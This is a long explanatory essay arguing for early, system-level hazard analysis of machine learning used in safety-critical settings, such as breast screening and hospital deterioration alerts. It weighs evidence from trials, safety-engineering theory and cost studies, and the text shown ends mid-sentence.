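# The case for early hazard analysis of machine learning in safety-critical systems

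## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules by hand. Hospitals, carmakers, plant operators and public agencies now use such models for decisions that, if wrong, can injure people or deprive them of something essential. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the dangerous states a system can get into, their causes and the safeguards needed. Safety engineers have practised it for decades on aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. Some researchers hold that anyone who builds a learned model into a safety-critical system should begin the analysis while the design can still change and before many people depend on the system. They also argue that large deployments and fast technical change make an early start more urgent.

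### A decision that moved to a model

Breast cancer screening is a well-documented case. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus or arbitration step usually settles the outcome, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) describes. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. In one half of the trial, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026), mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The model therefore replaced the second reader for most women in that half.

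Suppose the model gives a 3 to a mammogram that shows a tumour. One radiologist still reads the images, so the error harms the woman only if the radiologist also misses the tumour, the programme sends an all-clear, and the tumour grows in the meantime.

A radiologist may be more likely to misread a scan when a model's suggestion is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The product was simulated, with errors planted in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures are not estimates for a working clinic. Experience seems to matter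 a good deal, though how much varies with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false findings from an AI system reduced the share of aneurysm-free scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent. The share for very experienced readers did not change, but each group had only 30 readings.

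The rule for combining the readings matters too. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) pooled studies in which an algorithm replaced one of the two readers. Cancer detection hardly changed, but the effect on recalls, when women are called back for more tests, ranged from a modest fall to a 90 percent rise. The outliers were studies that counted a mammogram as positive when either the algorithm or the radiologist flagged it.

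MASAI therefore tested an arrangement of model, readers and rules. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) that this arrangement caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent under standard double reading. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The remaining cases are the two errors any detector can make: a miss (type II error), which is a failure to report something present, and a false alarm (type I error), which is a report of something absent. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio of those rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. This supports the trial's formal conclusion that the new arrangement is no more than a fifth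 worse, but it does not support the 12 percent cut in AusDoc's headline.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) adapts its basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare a rare reactor meltdown with frequent, moderately severe car crashes. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work it out together. A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can cause serious harm.

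Guide 51's definition of harm leaves out some losses that matter in public services. A person whose disability payment stops because of a wrong risk score has not yet suffered a physical injury. Hazard analysts often define harm more broadly, as any injury, damage or other loss that the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, want to prevent.

The National Academies' committee uses the word "hazard" without defining it, and usage varies between industries. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control in the whole system), a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm when conditions are unfavourable. In the screening example, the hazard is that a woman with a detectable tumour has left with an all-clear. Whether harm follows depends on how fast the tumour grows and whether she notices a lump and sees a doctor. A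 wrong score from the model is one possible cause of that state, and a tired radiologist is another. An engineer who examines only the model will overlook the radiologist.

A socio-technical system is technology together with the people, organisations, procedures and rules through which it works. Examples include a screening programme, a railway and a hospital ward.

### How a learned component differs from conventional software

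In conventional software, engineers write a specification of what each part must do, programmers write code to meet it, and testers check the code against it. For a learned component, as the National Academies explain, a set of training examples replaces the written specification. To build a pedestrian detector, a team collects street images, has people draw a box around each pedestrian, and runs an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's output matches the boxes as closely as possible. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Because a team can't collect an image for every combination of street, weather, light and clothing, the examples always leave gaps, and safety depends on the assumption that the model will behave sensibly in situations they don't cover.

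Ordinary specifications also have gaps, and programs have bugs, but an engineer can read a specification and look for missing cases. Reading the parameters of a large neural network does not reveal which situations its training left out.

Some error remains even where examples are plentiful. Training rarely brings the error to zero on the training data, and success there doesn't guarantee success on new inputs. The National Academies consider an error rate of 5 percent excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the benchmark measures errors per image, safety standards usually use failures per hour of operation, and one misread image among many need not cause a failure. Still, even a model with a hundredth of the benchmark error rate would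 fall far short. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap, which leaves the rest of the system to cope with the errors.

These errors are hardest to notice outside the operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system should work. They are also hard to notice under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Shift can arise because the training data missed part of the domain or came from a simulator, or because the mix of cases changes, as when a rural hospital adopts an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Such a system works well until a bear stands on grass, and then it returns a worthless label that looks like any other, a problem engineers call silent failure.

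Designers can add a detector that raises an alarm when an input is new or when the system has left its operational domain. The detector often relies on learned components too, and it also makes mistakes. A network learns only the features its task required, so if a new kind of object differs from the old ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the detector will miss the difference. Designers can test the detector on novelties they have thought of, but the National Academies note that they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the system will meet. These limits are a reason to plan safeguards early, since failures may go unnoticed, but also a reason to distrust any hazard analysis that ends at deployment.

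### Jacobs's statement of the claim

In *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, Freek Jacobs (2018) argued for early analysis because algorithms are taking control of systems that people used to run. He said that these algorithms will fail at some point, that it is hard or impossible to tell when, and that standards for showing such systems are safe are missing. He therefore set out to study possible failures before an accident rather than after one, and urged that we "map safety hazards as soon as possible". He treated the learned software as only one element of a socio-technical system.

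Jacobs wrote the work as a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology between March and October 2018. He combined a conceptual analysis of the literature, two interviews with industry experts, a review of two general safety standards and a simulation based on smart cameras. ProRail, the Dutch rail infrastructure manager, was trying to register freight wagons with these cameras. Jacobs accepted that using four methods in so short a time would limit the depth of his work. His call to map hazards soon is in the introduction, where he explains why the subject suits his degree programme, and none of the four methods tests whether early mapping prevents harm. The thesis is therefore useful mainly as a clear statement of the claim, and most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. One of its premises is also slightly out of date, because a 2022 standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers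 systems that work as intended but encounter situations they can't handle. Even so, the National Academies found in 2025 that standards bodies were only beginning to write down ways of reducing the risks of machine learning.

Jacobs's argument treats several claims as one, though some could be true and others false. One is that people must analyse hazards at the level of the whole system. This claim would be wrong if a model's error rates, measured on their own, predicted harm well enough wherever the model was used. The screening studies are evidence against such reliable prediction, since similar algorithms led to very different numbers of recalls under different rules.

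Another claim is that the analysis must begin early. The National Academies state that errors found late in design cost far more to fix than those engineers catch while setting requirements. This difference in cost does not show that late discovery also leads to more injuries. The claim would fail if analysts could find only the obvious hazards at the start and discovered the dangerous ones only in operation.

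The third claim is that scale and fast change make neglect more harmful. When hundreds of sites run the same model, one flaw can cause many failures at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. But wide use also brings experience, and a developer who finds a flaw at one site can fix it at all of them. Whether exposure or learning grows faster is an empirical question.

Someone could accept the claim about whole systems and still think that the best time to analyse one is after a trial period.

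### Three meanings of "early"

That last position shows how much depends on the word "early", which can refer to three different moments.

Before anyone chooses machine learning, the question is whether a learned model should do the task at all. Jacobs lists what to weigh: the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, the acceptable rate of each, whether current algorithms can approach those rates, and what people could do after an error. At this point, a conventional program or a person could still do the task instead. But there is no model to examine yet, so the analysis has to rely on the task and its setting.

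Before first deployment, the team has a design and perhaps test results, and the public has not yet faced the risk. Established practice already includes hazard analysis by this time. Engineers use functional safety assessment to evaluate possible failures and the safeguards against them. The National Academies describe eight basic steps in this process, starting with hazard analysis, which comes before safety requirements, design and testing. Jacobs recommends that managers analyse the risks a little before the design is finished, after specifying which tasks the model will take over and before letting development begin.

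Before wide deployment, the system is in real use at one or a few sites. For example, ward staff at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used to be the only ones who summoned the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a patient in sudden decline. Now the Epic Deterioration Index also alerts the team. The Hospitalist describes the index as an ordinal logistic regression model, a fairly simple statistical method. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the group set up a committee in February 2023 to validate the index at its flagship hospital. The committee examined how often alerts fired and for which patients, adjusted for oversensitivity, and decided to send alerts to the response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse. Ten more hospitals then adopted the system.

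RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that in its own study, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the algorithm was introduced. A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cause, and the senior author credited "the partnership around the algorithm". The pilot was a validation exercise and probably less than a full hazard analysis. It let the committee correct the alerts before ten more hospitals depended on them, though patients at the first hospital had already been exposed to whatever risk there was.

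Hazard analysis can be called early at different points in a system's development, and an argument for analysis at one point may not support analysis at another. For instance, evidence that pilot trials uncover hidden faults supports analysis before wide deployment, but gives little support to analysis before anyone has chosen a model. Early analysis in the full sense begins before the design is final and the system is widely used, and analysts revise it as the design and use change.

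A direct test of the claim would randomly assign similar projects to early or late hazard analysis and count the injuries. Because serious accidents are rare, such a trial would need a very large number of projects, so most of the support is indirect. Theoretical arguments can explain why starting early should help. Calculations can show how expected harm grows with the number of sites and the pace of change, given assumptions about both. Statistical and simulation studies, including Jacobs's, address how much testing can reveal about a model before it goes into use. Trials of methods such as STPA on machine learning systems can show whether analysts find hazards that engineers would otherwise overlook. Accident investigations can show whether anyone could have foreseen the causes of actual harm. Safety records of deployed systems give evidence of how often harm occurs and whether the rate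 falls as use spreads. Studies of practice, standards and law can establish whether developers do this work now and whether anyone requires them to.

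## Theoretical arguments for starting before the design is fixed

Accident research, statistical learning theory, technology policy and software economics each provide a theoretical argument about when hazard analysis should begin. The argument from technology policy, Collingridge's dilemma, supports waiting as much as starting early.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based her argument on accidents in which every component met its specified requirements. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives two examples, the losses of Ariane 5, a European rocket, and Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Both were lost because the designers had not planned for, or had misunderstood, the components' effects on the whole system.

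The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how ordinary such an interaction can be. The pilot had asked to take the Rozo approach, named after a radio beacon that the approach chart marked with an R. He typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helps pilots navigate. There, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the pilot's entry, from the crew's failure to check it to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. The crew could not have changed the chart, the database or the display during the flight.

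Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats accidents as failures of control. As *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes the model, a system consists of layers of controllers, each acting on the layer below and receiving feedback from it. A controller may be a program, a nurse, a hospital board or a regulator. An accident happens when these controllers fail to keep the system in a safe state under the worst conditions it meets.

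The argument for starting early has two premises. The first is that whether a model's errors hurt anyone depends on how the model interacts with people, procedures and equipment. The second is that designers settle most of those interactions early, when they decide what the model will do, who will act on its output and what that person will see. If both premises hold, an analyst who arrives later can only propose changes to arrangements that other people have already built on.

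The first premise has good support. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety and applies it to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Roel Dobbe, 2022) gives an example of why it is not sufficient. Engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But the officers who use it still have discretion, and if they patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there. When the police force retrains the model on those arrests, the bias comes back.

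A model need not be reliable for a system to be safe, because the rest of the system can stop the model's errors from doing harm. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, proper design of that wider system may even guarantee safety. That claim seems too strong when the safeguard is a person looking at the model's output. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made the radiologists less accurate, so the safeguard weakened when the patient needed it. The point also somewhat weakens the case for starting early, because a better workflow can sometimes make up for a poor model after deployment.

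The second premise has less support. Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years could be traced to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Projects write their requirements early, so if she is right, the decisive mistakes usually come early. But Leveson has also argued that investigators have no objective point at which to stop tracing an accident backwards, and an investigator who stops at the requirements will find a flaw there. Even if the requirements were flawed, an analyst might not have been able to see the flaw beforehand.

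Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. Three of them bear on timing:

- Lesson 1 tells designers to look for hazards in the whole system and eliminate them, instead of making each component more reliable. Since a hazard is a state of the system, designers are free to arrange things so that the system cannot get there. They have most of that freedom before they have arranged anything.
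- Lesson 5 is that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. Software has no physical limits to restrain it, so teams keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what it should do, or what it must never do. Outsourcing makes this worse by separating the programmers from the people who know the setting.
- Lesson 6 is that systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that the drift is predictable.

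Lesson 6 is a warning against relying on an early analysis alone. At Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, managers eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce in the years before the 1984 disaster. An analyst who studied only the original design would have counted on safeguards that no longer existed. Dobbe therefore recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to expose mistakes in the original hazard analysis and unsafe changes made since.

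Some of the early analysis does not need a model. Dobbe sets out four conditions for a controller, human or automatic. It must have a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, feedback about its state, and a working picture of how it behaves. A cancer screening programme could check these conditions on paper before choosing an algorithm. It might find that nobody tells radiologists which of the patients they cleared later turned out to have cancer, so they would have no way of learning what the algorithm misses.

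Dobbe thinks the same exercise would have exposed the hazard behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. That system was based on a picture of the process that left out what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe is judging with hindsight, but asking what happens to people the system wrongly accuses hardly requires it.

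Older methods of hazard analysis are hard to use early. In a HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of a design, so the team needs a design to work from. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that HAZOP and other tools of its generation also rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* call for methods that work during concept development and cover more than component failures. Leveson developed STPA from STAMP to do both. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP is as useful for AI, which theory cannot answer.

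### What an average leaves out

Learned models add a difficulty of their own, because the usual way of training them minimises an average. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, start from the standard formulation. Let X be an input, such as a scan, and Y the correct answer. A model h turns the input into a prediction h(X), and a loss function L measures how far that prediction is from Y. The expected loss is

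R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx,

where f describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs in the world. Nobody knows f, so developers collect m examples and minimise the average over those:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(x_m), y_m)].

Learning theorists call R(h) the "risk", but it is risk in the safety engineer's sense only if L measures harm. Usually L measures prediction error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

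An invented example shows what can go wrong. A hospital has records of 10,000 emergency patients, 10 of whom had a rare condition that kills quickly if doctors miss it. The developers compare two models, counting every wrong answer as a loss of 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 9,990 ordinary patients | 90 | 140 |
| Misses among the 10 rare patients | 10 | 1 |
| Average loss if every error counts as 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0141 |
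| Average loss if a rare miss counts as 1,000 | 1.009 | 0.114 |

Minimising the unweighted average error selects model A, which is right 99 percent of the time but misses every patient with the rare condition. If a rare miss is given a weight of 1,000, model A's weighted average error is almost nine times model B's.

Developers can put the 1,000 into the loss function from the start, and in this example that works, but somebody first has to know that the rare condition matters and decide how much. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project that predicted which poor rural applicants in India should get loans for solar panels. Applicants want approval whatever their finances, the lender wants to approve those likely to repay, and society wants equal treatment of religions and castes. Surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Using surnames in the model raised accuracy by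 a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, so whether that model was better depended on whose losses the developers counted.

Weighting also doesn't help with cases that are missing from the data. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such patient. Weighting the condition 1,000 times more heavily would then leave the training loss unchanged. The model's output for the first such patient it encounters would depend on the assumptions built into its form, which Varshney and Alemzadeh call inductive bias.

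Even an excellent average error rate is a poor guide to the results at a site that uses the model only a few times. Suppose that a model errs on average once in 1,000 cases and a small clinic uses it for 100 patients. The clinic has roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one error, and a single error would make its actual error rate ten times the expected one.

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more information could in principle remove. They apply the definition only where the consequences of an error are severe enough to count as harm. An advertising company, by contrast, can test its model on billions of clicks, and a bad advertisement seldom hurts anyone.

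Ordinary training ignores any harm that the loss function and the data do not represent. Developers choose the loss function and collect the data before they train, so somebody should identify the severe harms before developers train the version that people will rely on. This analysis does not have to come before all training, because developers can train a model again, and they may have built several prototypes by then.

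Some harms are also very hard to list in advance. A surgical robot can get into so many states that Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it very challenging to predict them all, let alone judge how harmful each would be. To learn which failures had injured patients and how surgical teams had recovered, they instead studied 14 years of US Food and Drug Administration adverse event reports, which existed only because hospitals were already using the robots.

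### Which safeguards can wait

A late hazard analysis can compromise safety because some safeguards are no longer available after deployment. Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four types of safeguard from general engineering, and these differ considerably in how late they can be adopted.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome. IBM used readable rules to predict which employees would resign within six months. The rules showed that some predictions depended on contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their employer, a pattern that would not continue. A team that has deployed an opaque model cannot get the same protection by adding explanations afterwards, because the explanation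 is not the rule that makes the predictions. The team has to replace the model and test the new one. Removing machine learning from the task is even harder once people have organised their work around it.

Safety reserves are margins for the unexpected, such as building a structure to carry several times its intended load. For a model h, let θ stand for the conditions that developers are unsure of, R(h, θ) for the model's expected loss under them, and R*(θ) for the lowest loss they could have achieved had they known θ. To build in a reserve, developers choose the model with the smallest worst-case ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ). They can retrain with such a reserve at any time, provided someone has worked out which conditions θ should cover. Reserves in hardware are harder to add later, since a vehicle whose sensor range is too short for its speed needs new sensors or a lower speed limit.

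A safe-fail system stays safe when it fails at its task, like a train with a dead man's switch. A model can do something similar by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. The usual trigger is closeness to the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this distance is unreliable where training examples are sparse, and suggest always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person. Programmers can add the trigger late, but it only helps if someone is available who has time and can still do the task. An employer who bought the model to save labour may no longer have anyone suitable. Where decisions take milliseconds, no person can step in, so the system needs a safe way to stop.

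Procedural safeguards include audits, training, posted warnings and the publication of data for outside scrutiny. Organisations can introduce most of these at any stage.

The safety measures still available late in design are probably the less effective ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank eliminating hazards among the most effective approaches, and redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive. They cite an earlier book by Leveson for this ranking, which concerns conventional engineering. If it also holds for machine learning, a project that starts hazard analysis late loses its most effective options first.

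### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Advocates of early analysis often argue that a system is harder to change once people depend on it. Sceptics can argue with equal justification that an analysis written before anyone has used the system is mostly guesswork. For example, a hospital planning an alert system has to guess how nurses will respond to it. A year after introducing it, the hospital knows, but by then it may have written the alerts into its procedures and reduced its other checks.

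The history of steam power gives some support to sceptics of early hazard analysis, because an analysis at the start could not have supplied the physics that engineers lacked. High-pressure engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Leveson recounts that engineers did not understand how pressure built up or what corrosion did, and that the safety devices they added did not work. Well after the middle of the century, a better understanding of steam generation led to procedures that rapidly reduced the accident rate.

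Early hazard analysis could still have done some good, because people can recognise a hazard without knowing its causes. Dulac and colleagues point out that nobody needs to predict every way a ship might sink to provide lifeboats. An early factory owner could likewise have kept workers away from the boiler without knowing why it might burst. Planners of a screening programme can foresee that the algorithm will miss some women's tumours, whichever features of a scan mislead it, and can decide in advance how to find those women. The dilemma applies most strongly to analyses that try to predict exact sequences of failure.

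Waiting does not always bring knowledge, either. NASA had known for two decades that foam came off the Space Shuttle's external tank during launch. But when Dulac and colleagues wrote, engineers still did not fully understand the problem, and every attempt to fix it had failed.

Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions correctable. For a machine learning system, that could mean starting at one or two sites, keeping staff who can still do the work by hand, and signing contracts that let the buyer leave. The team would write a hazard analysis early, expect parts of it to be wrong, and revise it as reports came in. RWJBarnabas Health did part of this when it tried its alerts at one hospital and changed who received them before ten other hospitals joined.

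This answer seems right to me as far as design goes, but it has a price.

Spare staff and parallel procedures cost money, often the money that the model was supposed to save. Reversing a decision protects later patients but does not help those already injured. Someone must also be willing to act on what the organisation learns. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Shuttle had over 4,000 components in its most critical categories and, at any time, over 3,000 waivers, under which NASA flew despite potential problems it had identified but not fully resolved.

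### Perrow's doubt

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that analysis at any stage could make some systems safe. Dulac and colleagues summarise his theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in order to dispute it. Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly alters the others. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no one could have foreseen or prevented, which he called a "normal" accident.

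Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system in which such accidents would be catastrophic.

That conclusion counts against relying on hazard analysis to make a chosen design safe, but it makes the earliest decision, whether to use the technology at all, the most important one. Applying it requires judging how complex and how tightly coupled a proposed system would be, which can be done from a rough outline. Breast screening is loosely coupled because a doubtful mammogram can wait for another reader, while a car that brakes and steers itself in traffic is much more tightly coupled.

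Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations replied that some dangerous and complex operations have very few accidents. They studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and credited this to agreement that safety and performance both come first, a culture of reliability, constant learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy. If they are right, good organisation can make up for hazards that analysts fail to foresee.

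Dulac and colleagues think the examples do not refute Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. On aircraft carriers in peacetime, officers can delay or cancel flights in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers themselves described stable technical processes that the staff understood almost completely, which a hospital does not have if its supplier replaces the model every few months.

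Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considered only redundancy as a means of improving safety. Engineers can also simplify a system by substituting harmless materials, removing unnecessary functions and separating parts that need not interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly argues that added controls can help if designers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and check them against it, but that controls added later tend to stop matching the real system. This is a reason to start early, since simplifying a design is easier before others depend on its complexity. Dulac and colleagues are not neutral, since they recommend Leveson's own method as the alternative. They also concede that analysts usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, and claim only that analysts can prevent whole classes of accidents.

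### The price of a late repair

The most familiar argument is economic. A mistaken requirement costs more to correct the longer it stays in a system, a premise the National Academies rely on. Hazard analysis uncovers mistaken requirements, so a project with a limited budget can correct more of them if it starts the analysis early.

NASA has produced some of the steepest estimates of how the cost of correcting a requirements error grows over a project. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) sets that cost at 1 unit if engineers find the error while still writing the requirements. The cost rises to 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

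The team estimated these figures in three ways: a bottom-up costing, a breakdown of total costs, and a top-down costing of a hypothetical project. It assumed a mix of hardware and software like that of a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. The figures are therefore partly estimates for hypothetical projects. The highest figure for operation is about fifty times the lowest.

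Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in project records in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). They list the NASA report among the few sources with real project data, but they were unimpressed by the earlier studies it cites. Of nine sets of figures in one of the report's tables, only one came from actual project data, in a 1981 textbook by the software engineer Barry Boehm, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

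The researchers' own data came from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. All used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and review in which developers log their working time by the minute. For each review, inspection or test, the researchers divided the total time by the number of defects removed. They then grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose and compared repair times across later phases.

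The median time to resolve a requirements defect was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The differences among these were not statistically reliable. The only comparison that stood out was for defects from the planning phase, which took three times as long to resolve in unit testing as in a requirements review. At the 90th percentile, where the hardest repairs should appear, requirements defects took three times as long in system testing as in a requirements review, but that difference was not statistically reliable either.

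These results also have limits. The records stop before delivery, so they cannot be used to check NASA's figures for operation. The typical project had six people and lasted two months, and many projects built banking systems or web portals. About a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation, and the researchers did not separate severe defects from trivial ones. Repair times varied so much that a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Two of the four authors disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process.

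The two studies also differ on integration testing, which both cover, so the missing period after delivery cannot explain the whole disagreement. NASA's lowest estimate for that phase is a 21-fold increase, while the medians in the software projects rose about two and a half times. One likely reason is physical hardware, since a changed requirement may mean rebuilding a part. Another is size. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may survive only in very large systems, or that modern tools and working methods have reduced it. They mention a million-line missile defence system in which late repairs cost only slightly more than early ones, and report that Boehm credited the developers' decision to remove architectural risks first. If he was right, early analysis can be the reason that late repairs cost little more than early ones.

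A steep rise in the cost of late design changes leads to more injuries only if organisations leave hazards in place because removing them costs too much. That is plausible, but neither study tested it.

It is useful to ask which parts of a machine learning deployment resemble NASA's spacecraft and which resemble a two-month software project. Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction between parts of an aircraft carrier. Mistakes in the ship's basic design may be too expensive to correct, but small teams can keep revising its lift controls and radar displays as long as the connections between them are well defined.

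Like the radar display, the model itself is often easy to change. A developer can change an alarm threshold in minutes and may be able to retrain the model in days. Retraining takes much more work when the training data lack a whole group of patients, because someone must first collect and label new cases. Every change to the model also requires new safety tests.

A workflow becomes harder to change as it spreads. While one hospital is trying out an alert, its managers can redirect the alert from nurses to a response team with a few meetings and some training. Once eleven hospitals use it, the same change means altering habits and procedures at each one.

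A mistake in a contract can last for years. A buyer who does not ask for access to error logs, notice of model updates or a right to audit may have to pay for them later or do without. Dobbe sees a related hazard in cloud platforms that bundle many services, because an organisation that depends on them may be unable to build its own safety requirements into the whole system.

Staffing is probably the closest parallel to the spacecraft. If a screening programme replaces the second reader with an algorithm and then trains fewer radiologists, restoring the second reader requires recruiting specialists whose training takes years, not just changing the software. Until then, the programme must either keep using the algorithm or screen fewer women.

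## How scale and fast change raise the expected harm

The harm to expect from a faulty model depends on how often people use it, how often it errs and how many of its errors get through:

expected harms = decisions made × rate of harmful error × share not caught.

A harmful error is one that would hurt somebody if nothing stopped it. The share not caught is the fraction of these errors that gets past the people, procedures and equipment around the model. The result is an average, so the actual number of harms may be higher or lower.

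### A million decisions a day

Suppose a model makes a million decisions a day, one in 10,000 contains a harmful error, and staff catch nine out of ten of these errors. The model makes 100 harmful errors a day, and the 10 that staff miss hurt somebody. If the fault takes 30 days to find, it causes 300 harms. If the developer had first released the model to 1 percent of users, the fault would have caused 3 harms in the same 30 days.

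Growth can also raise the share of errors that staff miss. If the number of decisions doubles but the number of staff checking them stays the same, they have half as much time for each case. If they then miss 20 percent of the errors instead of 10 percent, the daily harm rises from 10 to 40.

The benefit of a small first release depends on how people find the fault. In the example, finding it takes 30 days however many people use the model, which is reasonable if engineers are searching the logs for it. But sometimes people suspect a fault only because injuries accumulate. Suppose nobody suspects the model until it has hurt 20 people, and the repair takes another 14 days. At full scale, the model hurts 20 people in two days and 140 more during the repair. At 1 percent of that scale, it takes 200 days to hurt 20 people and then hurts one or two more during the repair.

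A developer who ends the small release after 30 days will therefore have seen about three unexplained injuries. If nobody realizes that they share a cause, the full release will expose everyone to the fault, and the total will still be about 160. With a hazard analysis written before the small release, the team could know which rare events to look for while few people are exposed.

### Advice, review and no review

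The share of errors that go uncaught depends heavily on who makes the final decision. A model may advise a person who decides, make decisions that a person reviews, or make decisions that take effect without review. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly classifies clinical robots by who has the authority to decide. It also recommends describing separately what the machine can do, what it recommends, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who can override it, because a single label can hide differences among these.

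Human review may catch far fewer than the nine in ten errors assumed above. If reviewers did no better than the inexperienced readers who saw wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, about 80 of the 100 daily errors would get through. This figure is pessimistic because those readers would have misread some images even without a suggestion.

The type of product does not determine whether a person or the software decides what to do. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorts devices by function, such as interpreting an image or producing a risk score. Two researchers working separately agreed on the function of 96 percent of the listings, so manufacturers' descriptions usually make the function clear. But one hospital may show a risk score to a nurse as advice, while another may use the same score to call a response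 team automatically.

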